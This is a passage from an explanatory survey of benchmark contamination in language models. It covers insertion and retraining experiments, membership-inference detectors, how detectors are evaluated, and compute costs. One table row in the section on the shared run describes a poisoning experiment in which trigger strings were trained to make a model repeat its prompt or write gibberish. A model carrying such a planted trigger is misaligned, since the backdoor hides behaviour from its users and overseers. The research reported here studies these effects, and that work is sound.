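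They fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, in equal-length runs with and without MuSR duplicates. The abstract gives gains of 18 to 22 points, but this range evidently includes improvement that also occurred without duplicates. The contaminated models scored 13.2 to 16.9 points higher on the duplicated items than the same models fine-tuned on clean data, and 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other items.

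Spiesberger and colleagues included four duplicates of each leaked MuSR item among 10,000 examples. They call this rate realistic because they estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given test item. But they found no natural duplicates of MuSR, and a rate measured on short programming exercises may not apply to long reasoning problems. They also acknowledge that pretraining could give different results.

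### What inserted copies leave out

The audits suggest that real leaks differ in several ways from the copies used in most insertion experiments. Researchers have tested some of these differences during pretraining, usually one at a time.

| Feature of real leaks | Example or likely source | Tests during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Partial text or no answer | The icehouse question with no correct option marked | Jiang and colleagues left out the answers, and Kocyigit and colleagues leaked half of each translation pair |
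| Wrong answers | Forums and homework sites | Apparently none |
| Another format | MMLU questions that exact search misses | Wei and colleagues used two formats of WinoGrande |
| Different wording | Solutions to the same programming exercise | Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrases of MMLU |
| Surrounding discussion | Explanations on the engineering website | Apparently none |
| Translation into another language | Translated copies of popular benchmarks | Apparently none for question-answering benchmarks |
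| Many items in one document | Online question collections | Little direct evidence |
| Unknown and uneven copy counts | A median of 12 for matched WikiHow items | Many studies vary the count, but choose it themselves |

Bordt and colleagues scattered single questions through the corpus to imitate leaks such as a question quoted in a Wikipedia article. They suspect that a whole benchmark in one document would have a similar effect but be easier to detect. They left out rewordings and translations because their small models might be unable to connect these with the original questions, and the results would then underestimate the effect of contamination.

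A complete, correct copy in the test format should usually help a model more than a typical match on the web. Experiments that insert such copies therefore probably overstate the effect of each match that an audit finds. They could still understate the total effect if the audit misses many altered copies.

### Comparing flagged and unflagged items

Developers have long used audits to estimate score inflation without training another model. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI flagged any benchmark item that shared at least one n-gram with the training data. It then subtracted the score on the unflagged items from the score on the whole benchmark, a difference that Singh and colleagues call the estimated performance gain.

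Estimates of how much contamination raises benchmark scores vary widely. Bordt and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 estimated gains of up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag. For the largest Llama 1 model, Singh and colleagues estimated gains of 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Their method, ConTAM, chooses the matching rule and threshold that give the most statistically significant gain for each model and benchmark. This reduces missed leaks but also favours rules that happen to flag easy questions.

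*HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports on models trained from scratch on instructions and answers. Scores differed significantly between questions that overlapped heavily with the training data and those that overlapped little in only one case, the larger model on DROP. It scored 85.5% on questions with at least 80% of their tokens in 13-grams that matched the training data, and 81.1% on questions with less than 20%. Its overall score was 82.3%, which is 1.2 points higher than on the low-overlap questions, and this is the estimated gain from the overlap. With 20-grams, the difference was no longer significant.

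Item difficulty confounds all these estimates, because a model that never saw the test questions might also score differently on the two groups. The Gaperon developers compared ten models' scores on the MMLU questions found in OLMo 2's training data with their scores on the rest. All ten did better on the flagged questions, by 3.8 to 8.5 points, and OLMo 2's difference of 6.2 points was not unusual. The other models may have trained on the same leaked questions, or those questions may be easier.

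The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 4.3 points higher on the WikiHow items found in its training data than on WikiHow items overall. For seven other models, which serve as a rough control, the difference was only 0.5 to 2.6 points. This suggests that OLMo 2 gained a little from the exact matches, but the comparison is imperfect because WikiHow pages are probably in many other training corpora.

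The method also fails when leaks affect both the flagged and unflagged groups, as in Jiang and colleagues' SQuAD experiment. Garlic, the deliberately contaminated Gaperon model, scored about 13 points higher on MMLU overall than its uncontaminated counterpart, but the gap between its scores on flagged and unflagged questions was only 2 points larger.

### Removing real overlap and retraining

Training one model on a real corpus and another on the same corpus without the matching text can measure the combined effect of the leaks already in the corpus, which insertion can't. Both models answer the same questions, so differences in item difficulty don't distort the comparison. The method also requires no assumptions about the number, wording or position of the leaked copies. Developers rarely make this comparison because they usually clean a corpus once and train only on the cleaned version,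 as in every *FLUX* run.

Kim and colleagues found that models score higher on a benchmark when words occur with similar frequencies in the training data and the benchmark. They built a filter that selects documents whose word frequencies resemble the benchmark's, then retrained models to rule out leaked test items as the reason the filter worked.

They removed every DCLM document that shared a 13-gram with any of the 12 benchmarks, about 820,000 documents. They then selected a fifth of the remaining documents in three ways: at random, with their filter, and with DSIR, an older method that also favours text resembling the benchmarks. For each selection, they trained a new 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch on the same amount of data, 70 billion tokens, which is about 2.6 times the compute-optimal amount. The table gives average accuracy on seven science and common-sense benchmarks.

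| Selection method | Original corpus | Overlap removed | Apparent inflation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.26 | 58.77 | −0.51 |
| DSIR | 59.42 | 59.88 | −0.46 |
| Word-frequency filter | 62.39 | 62.17 | 0.22 |

Two of the three models scored slightly higher after the removal, so the experiment shows no sign that the overlap inflated scores. The filter still beat random selection by 3.40 points, down from 4.13. Matching a benchmark's vocabulary can evidently raise scores without verbatim leaks.

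The result doesn't rule out a small effect. Each figure comes from one run, and scores on the random selection had a standard deviation of 0.56 points across training seeds. If the two runs vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so an inflation of 1 point could easily go unnoticed.

There was also little overlap to remove. In a separate check, Kim and colleagues flagged 161 of the 36,934 test items in these seven benchmarks, or 0.4%. If leaks had turned all 161 from wrong to right, accuracy over all the items would have risen by only 0.4 points. The published average could have risen somewhat more, because it weights each benchmark equally and 65 of the flagged items came from SciQ, one of the smaller benchmarks. The average did not include BoolQ and MMLU, which overlapped with the web text more than most benchmarks.

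The random selection also gave each leaked document at most a one-in-five chance of being in the original model's training data. A developer who trains on most of a corpus would include more of its leaked documents.

Kim and colleagues argue that a model can't have memorized test items if its training data contain no overlap with them, but this applies only to overlap their search could find. The 13-gram filter would have left most semantic duplicates in place, so the experiment measures the effect of nearly verbatim text, not of all contamination.

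Removing whole documents can also remove useful explanations along with test questions, so a lower score would not prove that the original model had memorized answers. Researchers could compare the two models on flagged and unflagged items separately. A loss confined to the flagged items would point to memorization, while a similar loss on both groups would suggest that the retrained model had missed generally useful text. They could also train a third model on the original corpus minus an equal number of similar documents that matched no test items.

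## Contamination detectors tested on simulated and on pretrained models

An audit requires the training corpus, and most developers of leading models keep theirs private. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that training data had not been disclosed for any of the ten models at the top of one leaderboard in October 2024. Evaluators of such models can only look for signs of a leak in the model's behaviour. Researchers call it membership inference when they use that behaviour to guess whether a given text was in the training data.

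Testing a contamination detector requires a model whose training data is known. Fine-tuning on a benchmark produces such a model with little compute, but it often leaves stronger traces than a leak in pretraining does, so a detector that works on the fine-tuned model may miss a pretraining leak.

### Three kinds of detector

#### Token probabilities

Training on a text makes its tokens more probable, so the simplest detector measures the loss on the text and treats a low value as a sign of exposure. But a plain sentence full of common words has a low loss in any good model. Min-K%, a method by Shi and colleagues, uses only the tokens that the model found least probable, on the assumption that unseen text contains more surprises. It has three steps:

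1. Run the text through the model and record the logarithm of each token's probability.
2. Keep the lowest k% of these values, for example the lowest 20%.
3. Average them. A result closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data.

Suppose a test question has ten tokens, and the two least probable have probabilities of 1% and 4%. Their natural logarithms average −3.9. If training on the question raised the two probabilities to 20% and 30%, the average would be −1.4. However, an easier question might also average −1.4 in a model that never trained on it.

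Min-K%++ is a normalised version of this score. Another variant, zlib, compares the loss with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text.

#### The order of the questions

Most benchmarks come as a file with the questions in an arbitrary order. A model trained on the file may assign that order a higher probability than other orders. Oren and colleagues based a test on this. It joins the questions in their published order, measures the probability of the whole text, and then does the same with the questions shuffled.

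If there was no leak and the published order is arbitrary, every order has the same chance of scoring highest. With 25 shuffles, the published order would come first by luck about 4% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs no unseen questions for comparison. Fu and colleagues caution that the order may not be arbitrary for coding and reasoning tasks. A benchmark might, for example, run from easy to hard.

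Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that this test can't detect questions that leaked one at a time, reworded or in another format. It would miss the leaks in two of the main pretraining experiments, because Bordt and colleagues scattered single questions through their corpus, and Wei and colleagues put at most one inserted text in each training sequence.

#### Examples from the same benchmark

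*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDeC, a method developed at Nvidia. CoDeC compares the average log-probability a model assigns to a benchmark item alone with the average it assigns when another item from the same benchmark comes first. The added item usually helps with an unfamiliar benchmark because it reveals the format and vocabulary. A model that has memorized the benchmark learns little from the added item, which may even disrupt its recall.

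For instance, an example might raise an item's average log-probability from −2.0 to −1.7 in a clean model but lower it from −1.2 to −1.3 in a contaminated one. The CoDeC score is the share of items whose average log-probability falls. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Nvidia uses the method, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes it as a complement to searching the training data for test items.

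### Measuring a detector's accuracy

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of seen items that the detector flags against the share of unseen items that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a random seen item as more suspicious than a random unseen one.

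Suppose three seen items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three unseen items score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The seen item scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a seen and an unseen item, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 78%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. An evaluator can't work out from a high AUC where to set the threshold for a new model.

### Why the unseen texts matter

A detector can have a high AUC for reasons unrelated to whether the model trained on the text. WikiMIA, a dataset that Shi and colleagues built to test Min-K%, treats Wikipedia articles from before a model's training cutoff as seen and later ones as unseen. The two groups also differ in topic and vocabulary. Das and colleagues, whose work Braun describes, showed that a classifier can separate them well without using the language model.

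Fu and colleagues produced this distribution shift on purpose. Using Pythia models trained on the Pile, a public corpus, they compared seen texts from one source with unseen texts from another. The AUC was high when the seen source was easier to predict and low when it was harder, although the model had trained on the seen texts in both cases.

More careful choices of unseen text can also mislead. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) looked up how often sentences from six novels occur in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, then made unseen versions by changing one word in each. The model found the original more probable in more than 90% of pairs. But the difference was about as large for originals with one copy in the corpus as for those with a hundred, so it mostly reflected the novelist's better choice of word. In a test on twelve famous lines, replacing the edited versions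 with newly written modern sentences raised the AUC for a 1-billion-parameter model from 83% to 94%, with the same seen lines.

Randomized insertion avoids the problem. Researchers randomly choose which questions from a single test pool to insert into the corpus. Dates, topics, difficulty and wording then have the same distribution in both groups, so nobody could tell from the text alone, better than by guessing, which questions were inserted. Braun describes this as the only method that makes the groups exactly comparable, and it requires control over training. Researchers must also remove copies of the questions already in the corpus, or some "unseen" questions would be in the training data.

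### Detection of pretraining data

Most detectors do poorly on pretraining data when the texts a model was trained on are comparable to the texts it wasn't. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested such attacks on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that the attacks did barely better than guessing in most settings. They attribute earlier successes to distribution shift between the two groups of texts.

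Fu and colleagues applied the same detectors to data from pretraining and from fine-tuning. They drew seen texts from the training split of each dataset and unseen texts from its test or validation split. The table gives AUC in percent. For models with several datasets, it includes the datasets with the lowest and highest average results.

| Model | Stage | Dataset | Perplexity of the first 200 tokens | Min-K%, lowest 25% |
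|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Pretraining | YouTube subtitles | 49.6 | 48.5 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Pretraining | arXiv papers | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | Pretraining | Coq proofs | 48.5 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | Pretraining | Isabelle proofs | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | UltraChat conversations | 60.1 | 61.5 |
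| BioMistral-NLU, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | DC-MTSample, medical text | 58.9 | 53.3 |
| BioMistral-NLU, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | RE-2012temp, medical text | 99.4 | 93.4 |

A researcher who validated detectors only on the fine-tuned dataset in the last row could be misled into thinking that perplexity is an almost perfect detector. That result is an exception even among fine-tuned datasets. It also depended on how much of each text the detector used, since the AUC was only 62.5% with the first 50 tokens. Fu and colleagues explain that these tokens belong to the prompt, which fine-tuning does not teach the model to predict. Traces of a leak in pretraining may therefore appear in a different part of the text.

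#### Results by number of copies

The Hubble models allow a more precise test because Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each inserted text a number of copies. The table gives AUC in percent for MMLU questions on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The unseen items are MMLU questions from the same pool that were assigned zero copies.

| Detector | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
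|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 52.9 | 62.8 | 85.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Min-K% | 52.9 | 62.6 | 85.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Min-K%++ | 58.0 | 73.1 | 94.3 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Zlib | 52.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 | 99.3 | 99.9 |

Detectors can evidently work on pretraining data if it contains enough copies of a text. Results for book passages and invented biographies followed the same pattern. A single average would hide this dependence on the number of copies. Min-K%++ has an AUC of 74.3% over all the inserted MMLU questions, but that figure does not reflect its performance on questions that leaked once or on those that leaked 64 times.

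A few copies can raise scores before a detector can reliably find them, since a single copy raised accuracy on three other benchmarks in the shorter Hubble runs. This doesn't establish how much an undetectable leak would raise the MMLU score of the model in the table.

Nik Khah found much weaker detection with natural copies. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, detection by loss had an AUC of 66% for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 59% for 10 to 99 and 57% for 100 to 999. Only the famous lines, with a median of about 1,200 copies, reached 83%. For these lines, the effect of memorization is hard to separate from the effect of fame, because they are also common in other corpora.

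The two results may be compatible. OLMo 2's corpus is much larger than Hubble's, and the model in this test was smaller. A text would need 1,920 copies in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens to appear as often as one with 64 copies in 500 billion tokens. The sentences were also only 10 to 16 words long, which gives a detector little evidence.

#### A more powerful test

Weak results could mean that the detectors are poor or that pretraining leaves little to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using a much stronger method called LiRA. For each target model, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a pool of web text. Each text was therefore in the training data of some reference models but not others, so they could estimate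 what loss to expect in each case.

Even with this information, the AUC stayed below 70% for models that made one pass over a compute-optimal amount of data. It was 69.9% for an 85-million-parameter model and 55.3% for one with about a billion parameters. A better detector would probably help with single copies, but this experiment suggests the improvement would be limited.

Detectors that use a model's internal activations have not solved the problem either. Braun reports that a method by Liu and colleagues had an AUC of 69.8% on WikiMIA. On models that Oren and colleagues had pretrained with known insertions, its AUC was only 54.0% for one copy and 51.9% for two. Braun's own version, which corrects for differences between the two sets of texts, found no contamination in those models. Its only apparent detection was not statistically significant once Braun included the uncertainty of the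 correction.

### The same detector after further training

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) offer the closest comparison between real pretraining and a simulation in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*. They used a method that combines several scores, including perplexity, zlib and Min-K%, to test the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on its pretraining data. They then trained the model with LoRA on further text from the Pile and applied the same method to that text. The table gives AUC in percent.

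| Amount of text | GitHub, pretraining | GitHub, LoRA | arXiv, pretraining | arXiv, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 49.6 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| One paragraph | 49.4 | 55.9 | 50.9 | 58.7 |
| One document | 49.8 | 57.9 | 52.3 | 58.2 |
| 500 documents | 47.9 | 88.5 | 71.8 | 100 |

On 500 documents from GitHub, the detector was useless for pretraining data but quite accurate for the LoRA data. The LoRA run made four passes over a small dataset shortly before the test, so repetition, dose and timing could all have contributed to the difference.

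But single sentences remained undetectable in both cases. This matters for benchmarks because many test questions are only a sentence or two long. For another model, Phi-2, detection of single questions reached an AUC of 79.3% after fine-tuning on answers with worked reasoning. The difficulty of detection therefore varies widely among fine-tuned models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also describes fine-tuned models as much easier targets than pretrained ones.

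### Testing a whole benchmark

Combining weak signals from many items can reveal a leak that no single item would. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Puerto and colleagues detected sets of 500 arXiv papers with an AUC of 94.3%, but single sentences gave 50.1%. However, 500 documents contain about 7 million tokens, five times as many as the MATH test set. For general web text, the AUC for 500 documents was 55%.

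*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three dataset-level methods on samples closer to the size of a benchmark. It used Pythia models of four sizes and 2,000 documents each from the training and test splits of four parts of the Pile. This gave 32 cases, and in half of them the model had trained on the data.

| Method | What it compares | Correct results |
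|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | The suspected data with similar data known to be unseen | 28 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The suspected data with artificial text from another model | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | Each item with and without an example from the same dataset | 16 of 32 |

LLM Dataset Inference did well here because the test split provided suitable unseen data. Evaluators rarely have such data for a public benchmark, and other differences between the two sets can look like evidence of training. Zarzecki and colleagues obtained correct results in 201 of 335 cases across all their experiments, which also included fine-tuned models.

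CoDeC was right in exactly half the cases because it flagged every split as contaminated. Zawalski and colleagues report an AUC of 99.9% for CoDeC, but they compared parts of the training data with datasets published after the training cutoff, which tests whether CoDeC can distinguish familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones. Zarzecki and colleagues instead tested whether it can distinguish seen from unseen text of the same kind.

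CoDeC's scores during training support this interpretation. In OLMo 7B, scores for the training datasets rose sharply within the first 2% of the run, before the model had trained on most of the text in those datasets, and then stayed largely stable. A model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had not seen.

Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high CoDeC score doesn't prove that a dataset was in the corpus, and they present the score's sensitivity to related data as useful. But that sensitivity limits what fine-tuning can validate. Fine-tuning raised the score above 90% in every case they tried, but a model trained only on a benchmark's official training set might also get a high score. The Hubble models would allow a stricter test, because researchers could compare CoDeC scores for MMLU questions that appear different numbers of times in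 the training data.

### The claim that fine-tuning is harder to detect

In an earlier study, *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) proposed the opposite, that contamination is harder to detect when it happens during fine-tuning than during pretraining. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on different shares of six benchmarks, with worked solutions in place of the original answers. None of the five detectors they tested, including Min-K% and the order test, consistently tracked the share of each benchmark used.

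The Min-K% results are positive numbers, although an average log-probability can't be above zero. Samuel and colleagues interpret the fall in these numbers after fine-tuning as a fall in probability. If the published values lack their minus signs, the text became more probable, as one would expect.

Min-K% didn't distinguish a partly leaked dataset from a clean one. Its value fell by 1.78 on the ARC-Challenge training set, half of which was in the fine-tuning data, and by 1.73 on the test set, none of which was. The model had probably become better at predicting this type of question in general. The order test also failed, giving stronger evidence of a leak for Big Bench Hard before the model trained on the benchmark than afterwards.

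These results show that some contamination from fine-tuning is hard to detect. The study had no pretrained model with a known leak for comparison, so the results don't show that contamination from fine-tuning is harder to detect than contamination from pretraining.

One of two reasons Samuel and colleagues gave for their hypothesis was that fine-tuning usually repeats its data only one to three times, while pretraining often repeats text through overlapping windows. But Hayes and colleagues describe a single pass as a common choice for large pretraining runs. The models Fu and colleagues tested were trained for a similar number of passes at both stages, about 1.5 to 2 in pretraining and 1 to 3 in fine-tuning. The datasets differed far more in size, with at least 825 gibibytes for pretraining and less than 10 gigabytes for fine-tuning.

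Repetition itself makes detection easier. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model in two separate runs, one with a single pass over a full dataset and the other with two passes over half of it, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The AUC was 62.0% with one pass and 74.4% with two. In real pretraining data, popular test questions may repeat because many websites copy them, while a rare question may appear only once.

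The other reason, that fine-tuning often uses altered answers, is more convincing. It applies to altered test data leaked at any training stage. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) reports a simulation in which exposure to Arabic translations of test data raised scores on the English version of MMLU, while Min-K%++ did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues also found that later training can weaken the evidence of contamination. Detecting verbatim test items in a freshly fine-tuned model is therefore one of the easier tests for a detector.

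## What realistic experiments cost and how researchers cut the cost

Most experiments on contamination use small models, short training runs or fine-tuning because pretraining a large model even once takes so much computing. Researchers, including Schaeffer and colleagues, usually estimate the amount with a simple formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights. At the compute-optimal training length, D is 20 × N, so C is about 120 × N², and doubling the number of parameters quadruples the compute.

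### The cost of one run

Wei and colleagues report the actual training times of their Hubble models on Nvidia A100 processors. Training on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 A100-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model and 7,620 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model needs eight times as many operations but took only 6.7 times as long, probably because it used the hardware more efficiently. Wei and colleagues chose its number of layers with that efficiency in mind.

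The table applies these speeds to other training runs. Apart from the two Hubble runs with 100 billion tokens, the A100-hours are estimates.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | A100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues, largest model | 344 million | 6.88 billion | 1.4 × 10^19 | 27 |
| Bordt and colleagues, largest compute-optimal model | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 3.1 × 10^20 | 580 |
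| Hubble | 1 billion | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10^20 | 1,130 |
| Hubble | 8 billion | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 7,620 |
| Kocyigit and colleagues, larger model | 8 billion | 325 billion | 1.6 × 10^22 | 25,000 |
| Hubble | 8 billion | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10^22 | 38,000 |
| A model of this size trained for as long as Llama 3 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.1 million |

On the 64 processors that Wei and colleagues used for their larger models, the run in the last row would take about two years. Training a clean baseline on the same processors would double the time. An experiment with three copy counts, three insertion times and three random seeds would need 27 contaminated runs and 3 clean ones, or about 34 million A100-hours in total. It would cost about $34 million for each dollar of the A100's hourly price.

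Training commercial models can take far more computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. A run at that limit would take as much computing as 139 of the 15-trillion-token runs in the table, and about 7 million times as much as training the largest model in the MATH experiments.

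A project also uses compute beyond its final runs. Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 A100-hours in total. If training time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, training their eight core models and 13 additional ones took about 126,000 of those hours. The rest presumably went to preliminary experiments, evaluation and slower early versions of the setup.

### Obstacles that money alone doesn't remove

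Even with unlimited computing, a research group would not have the training data of most leading models. It could build a substitute corpus from public sources, but the surrounding text, the order of the data and the number of leaked test-set copies would differ from those in the original data.

Kocyigit and colleagues also couldn't be sure their baseline was clean, because their search for test examples in the public corpora could have missed reworded copies. The matches they did find forced them to drop 1,581 of 13,208 test examples, or 12%. They dropped 7% of the examples from the WMT tests and 30% from the tests in the three languages they had left out of the corpus, where most of the matches were probably on the English side.

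It is also unclear how far results from affordable models extend to larger ones. Kocyigit and colleagues found that contamination had a much stronger effect at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion, but they caution that the trend may not continue. Schaeffer and colleagues expect contamination to interact with real reasoning ability in the largest models in ways that their smaller models couldn't show.

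The uncertainty from chance variation is partly due to the cost of repeating training runs. Schaeffer and colleagues trained one model per condition. Kocyigit and colleagues used a single data order and one set of starting weights for each model size, and they focused on averages because scores for individual language pairs changed from one checkpoint to the next. More runs would make the averages more precise, but the score inflation in any one released model could still differ from the average.

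### What each saving gives up

Using a smaller model usually saves the most, but the model can be too weak for whole benchmarks. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared two versions of OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters despite its name. One trained on 210 billion tokens and the other on 4 trillion. The shorter run used about a nineteenth of the computing, but its average score on 16 benchmarks was only 2.8 points lower (43.0% compared with 45.8%). Both models were too small to be good subjects for studying leaks of difficult questions, since they scored 2.4% and 3.4% on GSM8K and were close to guessing on MMLU.

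Branching from saved checkpoints cut the total training computation in the translation experiments by 53.6%. The saving was about half because each branch trains only the part of the run after its leak begins. That part is 70% of the run for a leak at 30% or one spread from 30% to 90%, 40% for a leak at 60%, and 10% for a leak at 90%, an average of 47.5% across the four. Branching therefore saves the least computation when the leak is early. With 42 conditions, the experiments still took as much computation as about 20 full runs for each model size. For the larger model, that would be about 500,000 A100-hours at Hubble's speed, or 2.5 times the total for the whole Hubble project.

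Continuing an open model's training from a public checkpoint saves more, because its developers have already completed the first part of the run and trained the clean baseline. The rest of the run can still take a lot of compute. Bordt and colleagues stopped training the contaminated OLMo-7B after 25,000 steps, about 167,000 steps before the end of the full run. The method also limits researchers to models whose developers publish their checkpoints and training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for such experiments with OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.

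A fourth option is to give different questions different numbers of copies within one run, as Bordt and colleagues did. Schaeffer and colleagues, who call this "a cheaper but messier design", instead trained a separate model for each number of copies, and write that the expense limited the size of their models. By the formula, training nine models with 344 million parameters, one for each number of copies from 0 to 3,162, takes as much computing as training one compute-optimal model with about 1 billion parameters.

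In return, training on one number of copies could not affect their results for another. In a shared run, a question with 144 copies might help the model answer a similar question with four. The groups of questions may also differ in difficulty, which would look like an effect of the number of copies.

### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk extended the idea of sharing a training run to unrelated research questions in *Train Once, Answer All*. They retrained OLMo-2-1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the compute-optimal amount, with ten experiments built into the data. The experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the total. About 2.6 billion of these were ordinary text from an unused part of the same corpus, so the unusual material made up about 0.5% of the training data.

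| Experiment | Tokens changed | Change to the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark contamination | 106 million | Test questions with answers, 4 to 144 copies each | Accuracy about 1 to 19 points higher than on held-out questions |
| Knowledge acquisition | 26 million | Paraphrased texts about invented entities | 25% of questions about them correct |
| Mathematical reasoning | 180 million | 500,000 artificial school problems | 99.6% on new one-step problems (baseline 39.2%) |
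| Memorization patterns | 246 million | Conversations ending in rare, random or improbable tokens | Rare tokens easiest to detect |
| Verbatim completion | 1.1 billion | Removal of 1,000 passages | The model still completed 74.4% of them |
| Watermarks | 210 million | Random noise added to the numerical form of the text | Noise detectable, especially if added late |
| Poisoning | 235 million | Trigger strings paired with unwanted behaviour | Triggers made the model repeat its prompt or write gibberish |
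| Forgetting curves | 19 million | Nine whole batches replaced | The model learned each batch, then largely forgot it |
| News articles | 152 million | 1 to 100 copies, whole or in pieces | No results reported |
| Similar text | 1.5 billion | Unused text from the same corpus | No results reported |

The run took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, or 2,880 H100-hours. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for the same multiple of its compute-optimal length would take about 22 times as much compute.

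The clean baseline took much less compute than a second full training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk gave their model the same starting weights, data order and learning rates as the original OLMo-2-1B for the first 90,000 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000. For the baseline, they took the original model's checkpoint at step 90,000 and repeated only those last 10,000 steps, without the inserted data.

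The two models remained very similar. On 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, the model trained with the experiments scored 55.15% and the baseline scored 55.51%. The researchers also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters on the same modified data, and the effect of contamination grew with model size.

#### The contamination results

The contamination experiment used the same seven benchmarks as Bordt and colleagues. Including four copies of a test question in the training data raised the score by about 1 point, and including 144 copies raised it by 19. In the earlier compute-optimal model of almost the same size, the increases were about 16 and 43 points. The much longer training run probably accounts for most of the difference, although the question format and training data also changed.

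The 1-point result is fragile. For a separate set of questions, the copies appeared only between one and two times the compute-optimal training length. After a long stretch of clean training, accuracy was still significantly higher on questions with 4 and 144 copies, but not on those with intermediate numbers of copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the four-copy result reflects differences between the groups of questions, and a similar difference could account for much of a 1-point effect. The advantage at 144 copies is harder to explain this way, and suggests that the model may never entirely forget such heavy contamination.

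In the verbatim completion experiment, the researchers found passages that the original model could reproduce, removed every exact copy from the corpus and trained a new model on the rest. The new model still completed most of the passages. Many were software licences and other standard texts, so close variants probably remained in the corpus. A detector that prompts a model to complete a test item word for word could therefore report a leak of the exact text when the corpus contained only variants.

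### Testing for interference

A shared run gives valid results only if each experiment would have had the same outcome on its own. Checking this directly is impractical, because ten experiments can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead use a short test on an existing model:

1. Take the original OLMo-2-1B checkpoint after 210 billion tokens and measure the outcomes of all the experiments.
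2. Train it for 100 steps, with one experiment's data replacing about 1% of the ordinary text.
3. Measure all the outcomes again.
4. Return to the same checkpoint and repeat the process for each of the other experiments, then once with all their data together.

The results form a grid, with a row for each set of inserted data and a column for each outcome. If inserting the poisoning data changes benchmark accuracy, for example, the two experiments interfere. Each short run uses about 0.1% as many tokens as the full one, so the whole test adds about 1% to the compute. To see how much the outcomes vary by chance, the researchers also trained the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without inserting anything and measured them every 100 steps.

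The researchers first tried their test for interference on ten benchmarks they expected to affect one another. Training on the ARC-Easy answers raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so the test can detect interference. This is also a reason not to use one benchmark as the clean control for a similar one in the same run. The researchers found no significant interference among the experiments in the shared run. The results were similar with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

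The test couldn't cover the verbatim completion experiment, which requires certain passages to be absent throughout training. The checkpoint had already been trained on those passages, and leaving them out for 100 steps would not undo that.

The method is also somewhat circular. Researchers pretrain models from scratch because they don't know whether short continued training gives the same results, yet this test uses short continued training to decide whether the pretraining experiment is valid. Inserting the data at a high dose should reveal direct interference, but it could miss an interaction that develops slowly, such as one experiment's data changing how quickly the model forgets another's.

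The shared run also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, including the effects of repetition and forgetting on contamination, which makes the conclusion more credible. However, Bordt and Pawelczyk aimed to reproduce the general findings rather than the exact numbers, so moderate interference could have gone unnoticed.

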